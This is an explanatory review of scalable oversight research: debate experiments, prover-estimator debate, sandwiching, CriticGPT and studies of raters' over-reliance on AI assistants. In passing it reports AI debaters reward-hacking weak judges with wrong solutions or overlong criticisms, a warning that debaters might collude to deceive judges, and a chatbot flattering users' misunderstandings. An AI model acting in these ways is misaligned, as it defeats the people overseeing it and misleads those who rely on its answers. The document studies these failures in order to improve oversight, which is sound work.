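Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 6 primes from 0 to 15, but suppose Alice claims 7. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. She says 4 from 0 to 7, which is correct, and 3 from 8 to 15, where there are only 2. Bob picks the upper half. Alice has to divide her 3 primes, and she claims 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, and finally Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge knows that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

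If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can trace the error to a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check one number at the end. Bob makes four choices for 16 numbers and would need only 20 for about a million. A short debate can therefore be evidence about a calculation far too long for the judge to follow.

The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters who always make the best possible move, which here means Bob can count the primes in any range. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges.

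In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", two programs debated which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge, a small image classifier, recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program had to say in advance which wrong digit it would argue for. When it could change digits during the debate, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4%.

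### How a quotation exposes a false claim

To test debate in ordinary language, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. Many experiments create this gap by letting only the debaters read a story, while the judge sees just their arguments and quotations. In some of these experiments, software marks each genuine quotation so the judge knows the words appear in the story.

Suppose the judge has to decide why a captain turns her spaceship around. Mia correctly argues that the captain has learned a crew member is still alive on the moon they left. Tom argues that the ship is low on fuel, and quotes the line "The needle had been in the red since morning." The quotation is genuine, and the judge now thinks Tom is 75% likely to be right.

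Mia replies that Tom's line comes from before the ship refuelled. She quotes a later one, "They filled both tanks at the relay station," and another in which the captain hears the missing man on the radio. Tom says the new fuel must have leaked. The judge asks him for a quotation about a leak and he can't give one, so she ends the debate 95% sure that Mia is right.

Tom misled the judge with a true quotation by leaving out what happened next. If he had been her only adviser, she might never have thought to ask about refuelling. An opponent who knows what is missing makes such omissions riskier.

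### Experiments with a hidden story

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help judges who hadn't read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

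Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer, interactive debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories, so judges couldn't use what they already knew. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, and each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

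The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an answer. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the model tries to make a falsehood convincing. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The mistakes also had different causes. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would presumably do more often. In 46% of the mistakes in debate, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation, which a more skilled debater should do less often. This suggests that debate could improve as models do. But debate was no better than consultancy when the human debaters were replaced by GPT-4, which has long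 since been superseded.

Judges also stopped too soon. In a third of the mistakes in debate, the judge had ended it after one round or just after changing her mind, so nobody could answer her final reasoning. The scoring rule encouraged her to continue if she expected to learn enough:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a well-calibrated judge can expect a score of about −0.81 when 75% sure and about −0.29 when 95% sure. That improvement would outweigh the penalty for ten more rounds.

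*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters and swapped the sides between debates so that an answer's position wouldn't favour it. Later reviews of this work report that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasiveness seems to have helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent, at least while that debater could quote the story they were debating.

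*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) went further by training debaters to win. It also examined separately the parts of debate that help the judge. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments from advisers for both answers, but the advisers don't respond to each other.

| What the judge reads | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
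|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer. Letting the models respond to each other added 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Judges were about as accurate after one turn as after two.

Consultancy is a weak baseline in many of these studies because the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If a real assistant is right 95% of the time, a person who always accepts its answers will be too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. A fairer test would let the adviser choose its answer, or compare debate with a judge working alone.

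Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with judges answering alone, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the adviser's side was random. When the models could choose their answers, they convinced judges of the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden.

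### When the judge can see everything

A judge who hasn't read a story could understand it if she had time. An evaluator looking at a million lines of code has the text but can't follow it, so quoting a line to her may not help much. Studies in which the judge lacks the debaters' skill, rather than access to the text, are therefore closer to the situation debate is meant for.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see both the task and the proposed answer, judged whether the solution was right. The adviser in the comparison also defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for a falsehood. The last column shows how much debate raised a score that gives equal weight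 to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

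The two small differences could be due to chance. Debate failed for two pairs even though the debater solved more problems than the judge. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. When debate helped, judges mostly stopped accepting wrong solutions, the error that trains a model to bluff.

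Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from a single critique. This agrees with the small effect of rebuttals on easy questions about the hidden stories, but it fits poorly with the theory, which holds that longer debates let a judge settle harder questions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding anything from them. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The team recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

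In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people). Among people who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Because the debate group started below 50%, guessing again would also have improved its accuracy on average. The single-adviser group started at about 50%, so guessing again would have left its accuracy about the same on average.

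Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In many tests, debate had little effect. A developer who used weaker models to judge debates would need to check that debate helped those models judge more accurately.

### What happens as the gap grows

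Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how debate would work as debaters became much more capable than their judge. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Engels and colleagues took each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, then measured separately how well it did as a debater and as a judge. In an Elo system, a gap of 400 points gives the weaker side about a 9% chance of winning. More capable models were better judges, but they were hardly any better at misleading a judge. The researchers considered this promising, because a good judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

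They estimated that oversight through debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, and that the rate would fall towards 50% as the gap grew. A judge who picked a side at random would also succeed 50% of the time. The estimate even allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one, which then helps oversee the next.

Debate still had the highest success rate of the four kinds of oversight studied, with the others between 9.4% and 13.5%. But an overseer acting at random would almost never succeed at the other three, so the comparison makes debate look better than it is. Debate's 51.7% is also an extrapolation, because the models' ratings spanned only 274 points. The models are all now out of date. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

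### Training models through debate

In most of these experiments, models that were already trained debated to help a judge. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. Training this way also gives the debaters a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash solved each problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, for example, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Except in one comparison, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

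Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge's verdicts were about as accurate late in training as early on. Alice's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the program.

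Debate raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but it also prevented most of the later decline. This is useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Burns and colleagues had the same problem with models trained on weak evaluators' labels.

The game worked only after the team limited how much Bob could write. In early runs, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped him from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem, in which Alice became more accurate but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

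### When the debaters know less than the judge

If the judge is usually right before the debate starts, she has more to lose from it. Suppose she is right with probability *h*, and the debate corrects a share *f* of her mistakes but overturns a share *g* of her right answers. Her accuracy changes by:

(1 − *h*) × *f* − *h* × *g*

Suppose a debate corrects 30% of a judge's mistakes and overturns 5% of her right answers. A judge who is right half the time improves to 62.5%, but one who is right 90% of the time falls to 88.5%. Debate helps the second judge only if the share of her mistakes it corrects is more than nine times the share of her right answers it overturns. Debaters who know less than she does will probably correct fewer of her mistakes, making this condition harder to meet. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic no better than the judge at recognising right solutions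 gave no benefit.

Weak debaters can still be useful when they offer something the judge can check. In the election example, a model that usually knows less about politics than the judge could point out that there are 538 electors. She can work out for herself that 250 isn't a majority, so it doesn't matter how often the model is right about other things. A debater might also have read a document she hasn't seen, or noticed a mistake she made because she was tired.

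Training weak models through debate still reveals little about their honesty, because they rarely know something the judge doesn't. Debate also can't expose a mistake that neither debater recognises. Two copies of one model are evenly matched, but they have learned the same misconceptions. If both wrongly believe the town library opened in 1971, neither will object when the other gives that date.

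### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always find the half of the range where Alice had lied. In a harder case, he might know that her conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in her argument. Suppose she divides a problem into 100 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither of them can identify it in a reasonable amount of time. If Bob has to name the wrong step, he can only guess, and he will lose 99 times out of 100.

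Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by believing Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 100 steps. Lying would then be easier than refuting a lie, even with a perfect judge and equally capable debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each step is to be right instead of finding the wrong one. In this example, he can give every step a 99% chance. Alice can then challenge one of his estimates, and the debate continues on that step. Unless she can tell which step is wrong, any step she picks has a 99% chance of being right as far as she knows. That matches Bob's estimate, so she can't expect to gain by challenging it. Bob's estimates show that the whole argument is unreliable, although he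 never finds the mistake.

If Alice hides a mistake in the same way in the next round, Bob's estimate for that step will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of steps (1 in 10,000 for 100 steps). In the general version, the debaters earn rewards in every round.

The guarantee assumes that the debaters have similar computing power, because a much stronger Alice might find the wrong step when Bob couldn't. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for its steps can't greatly change the conclusion.

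A long chain of reasoning often fails this second condition. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are right, and a dishonest Bob gives each one a 99% chance of being right. He is off by only one point per step, but if the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right appears to be 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 10 steps, it would appear to be about 90%. Alice would therefore need a shorter argument, or several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion. The protocol protects honest debaters only on questions that have such an argument, and the judge must still be able to settle the smallest disputed step.

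### The judge's own biases

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, however good his argument is. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined whether style could also sway a judge. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, they rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, include more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely more on information that judges had seen early. The 369 judges received a bonus for identifying the culprit.

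These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The average may be too high for ordinary debates, because the team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six models. The researchers also left the opponent's words unchanged. A real opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon, which is the protection debate is supposed to provide.

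Arguing for the truth may also help models less in debate than it helps humans. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found this difference in persuasion outside debate.

Model judges can be biased too. When Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about a topic before judging, debate mostly strengthened that belief. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for judges given a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for those given a true one.

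Using several judges may help. Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts into group votes, giving more weight to confident judges, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among identical model judges, discussion mainly led the minority to adopt the majority's view, and judges that were right switched more often than judges that were wrong. Panels of different models did better.

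A developer could also train only on verdicts that judges felt sure about. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. But keeping only those confident verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the total, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong. If debaters could predict which falsehoods made judges confident, training would reward them for defending those falsehoods.

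## Non-experts with AI assistance, scored by experts

People who have judged a debate can be confident but wrong, so their own opinion can't show whether a model's help improved their judgement. Researchers need someone else who knows the answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The first group oversees the model, and the second checks the result. Cotra called this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

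### The model in the middle

Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but if someone described their symptoms, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. In a sandwiching experiment, people without medical training would try to get the best advice they could from the model. They could question or train it however they liked, but they couldn't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Once these non-experts were satisfied, doctors would compare the model's advice with the advice they would have wanted it to give.

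The doctors must not take part until the scoring at the end. If they helped with the training, the model could learn from them, and the experiment would show nothing about cases where nobody knows more than the model. Researchers can change their method and repeat the experiment after each round of scoring, but they are looking for a method that works the first time on a new task, without expert scores.

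One commenter on Cotra's post thought people had failed to solve this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. The commenter expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract than the two of them could produce together. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but hoped that attempting it would produce some.

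### When nobody knows more than the model

Sandwiching requires people who know more than the model, and they become harder to find as models improve. For example, Microsoft's diagnostic system outscored generalist doctors, so those doctors could not have marked its answers under the same conditions. Researchers would need specialists, or cases where later tests had settled the diagnosis.

Cotra considered what to do when a model is better than everyone at something, such as picking stocks. If the same tools had helped people at several skill levels, in several fields, to match the judgement of more skilled people, she saw no particular reason why the tools should stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. That is reasonable for a small step, but the argument is weaker for a model far ahead of everyone, whose explanations even the best people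 might not be able to follow.

Researchers can also create the gap artificially by giving capable people too little time, using questions with known answers, or planting mistakes so that whoever planted them knows where they are. The experiments that followed Cotra's proposal used all of these methods.

### Exam questions and stories with a chatbot's help

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using existing answer keys instead of experts. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, now long superseded, trained with the RLHF method of Bai and colleagues. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, many of them from professional exams. The other used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

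A data-labelling company recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot, which they could question however they liked, and another 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
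| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best. On average, its help closed the gap between one person working alone and the experts by 55% on the exam questions and 63% on the stories.

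The participants worked out for themselves how to use an unreliable assistant. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and background before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on. They also restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether its answers were consistent. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check them.

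Participants also noticed that the chatbot readily accepted corrections. This helped when they had spotted a real mistake, but the chatbot sometimes went along with their misunderstandings.

The results probably overstate how well the method works. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because the design requires people who know less than the model. These were also the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. A real overseer wouldn't have that feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, though, since participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

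### Confident and misled

With the assistant, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. For the stories, this was close to their actual accuracy. On the exam questions, they went from slightly underconfident alone to slightly overconfident with help.

The combined votes were much more overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. These errors made up about 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers. The voting method multiplied the four people's probabilities, which treats their errors as independent, so four people who are each 80% sure of the same answer count as more than 99% sure together. But all four had questioned the same chatbot, and if it gave them all the same false fact, their votes provided little more evidence than a single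 vote.

One participant had to identify the leadership style that made people most productive in a 1939 experiment. The answer was authoritarian. The participant asked about the hands-off and authoritarian styles in separate conversations, and the chatbot said neither was correct. In the first conversation, it said the democratic group had been the most productive. In the second, it ranked "participative" leadership above both the authoritarian and democratic styles. The participant chose democratic. Restarting a conversation can expose random mistakes, but here the chatbot wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership both times. Its answers did contradict each other about democratic leadership, which a more suspicious reader might have noticed.

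### Pointing out flaws in a summary

An assistant can also help by pointing out specific flaws, which a person can check one at a time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People had to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and some first saw up to eight model-written criticisms.

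To get an answer key, the team had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. The writers also judged whether the criticisms of their summaries were valid. They approved 73% of those made without help and 71% of those made with it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. But because there were more criticisms in total, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

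People also rated the model's ordinary summaries lower when they had help, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They found flaws in 78% of the summaries with help and 54% without it.

Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model trained both to write summaries and to criticise them reported every flaw it could detect. They compared how well it could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. Even the larger models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their criticisms, and the gap between these two abilities did not clearly shrink with model size. The reporter in the vault example was meant to make a model report such knowledge.

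### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. They then rated several criticisms of the altered code, partly on whether each mentioned the inserted bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly.

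For example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir_old". CriticGPT pointed out that someone could exploit this by giving a folder a similar name. But it also criticized the function for only reading files, though nobody had asked for one that could change them.

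CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time. But its reviews contained many more trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs than people's did.

A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate reviews for each program and chose the one with the highest total:

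total = reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised

A larger *k* favours longer reviews. The team did not know which value would be best for training, and that probably depends on who reads the reviews. If 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, a cautious critic might find 10 of the bugs and wrongly criticise 4 sound programs, while a thorough one might find 16 and wrongly criticise 24.

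| Person using the critic | Wrong verdicts with the cautious critic | Wrong verdicts with the thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every criticism | 14 | 28 |
| Rejects three-quarters of the false ones and none of the true ones | 11 | 10 |

The thorough critic is better only for someone who can reject most of its false alarms. Contractors working with CriticGPT rejected some of them. The reviews they wrote with it were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, but still more than reviews people wrote unaided.

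OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison can't show whether the critic helped people notice real problems, picked out the worse answers, or swayed people into giving some of the lower ratings.

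The planted bugs were also harder to find and more serious on average than natural ones, and the critic learned to overlook some kinds of mistake that contractors seldom planted. Staged thefts in the vault are similarly unrepresentative of real ones.

Finding more bugs doesn't always lead to better verdicts. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, and a single criticism usually missed the error in the incorrect solution.

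### How help can make a good rater worse

Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time when she works alone, and her assistant is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 true-or-false questions, both are right on 60, only she is right on 20, only the assistant is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. Her accuracy with the assistant's help is:

accuracy = 0.80 + 0.15*f* − 0.20*g*

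Here *f* is how often she switches to the assistant's answer when only the assistant is right, and *g* is how often she switches when only she was right.

| How she uses the assistant | *f* | *g* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Adopts every verdict | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Gives in to half of its disagreements, whoever is right | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Usually recognises which of them is right | 80% | 20% | 88% |
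| Always recognises it | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an assistant's advice and make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. This rater benefits only if *f* is more than a third larger than *g*. An assistant that makes every answer sound equally convincing raises both and makes her less accurate. An assistant less accurate than she is can still help her a great deal if she can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

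### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), measured over-reliance on AI in people who check facts. It used 1,918 sentences from Gemini replies. More careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

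The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then gave workers different parts of the AI's output to help with the difficult sentences. When workers saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the AI was right, the best result of any version. But if the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

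Only one version helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict.

| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's hidden verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's hidden verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The second difference could be due to chance. Another version showed a case for each verdict, like a one-round debate, and made no significant difference. It contained twice as much text as any other version, so people may have ignored it.

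For the difficult sentences only, the researchers used a majority vote of workers who had seen the quotations, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

The benefit did not last into a later round with more practised workers, whose individual accuracy without help was 82.7% across all sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing workers the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. More accurate raters, like debate judges who are usually right already, have more correct answers that help can change to wrong ones.

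### Whose judgement is it?

Suppose the rater who is right 80% of the time defers to her AI assistant in 90% of their disagreements, whoever is right. Her accuracy falls to 75.5%, and she overrules the assistant on only 3.5 questions in 100. A model trained on her ratings learns mostly what the assistant approves of, including its mistakes. The developer might still say that people judge its models, because a person approves every rating, even when the assistant suggests it.

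Accepting the AI's verdict can still be the best way to be accurate. A typical worker in the DeepMind study would have raised her accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7% by adopting all the AI's verdicts. This deference is warranted, but if she never disagrees, the developer would get the same ratings without her. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that she used her own judgement. A better test is whether her verdict changes when the AI is wrong.

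By that test, the contractors who worked with CriticGPT contributed something, because they often deleted its comments, which left fewer invented bugs in their reviews. They added their own comments less often, so the problems they considered came largely from CriticGPT. A person who only goes through an assistant's list can remove false alarms but won't find problems the assistant missed.

In DeepMind's system, people decide the roughly 15% of sentences where the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and the AI decides the rest. But about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the threshold, so no person would check them under this system. Even when people get the best form of help, those 125 make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

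As a precaution, the rater can record her own verdict before she sees the assistant's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and some of Bowman and colleagues' participants also found it better not to hear the chatbot's answer too early. This takes the rater longer, but it gives the developer an independent opinion to compare with the assistant's.

Measuring how often the rater accepts the assistant's mistakes still requires someone who knows when the assistant is wrong. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Developers could still plant errors and count how many the rater catches, but that would only test her on mistakes that somebody already knows how to make.
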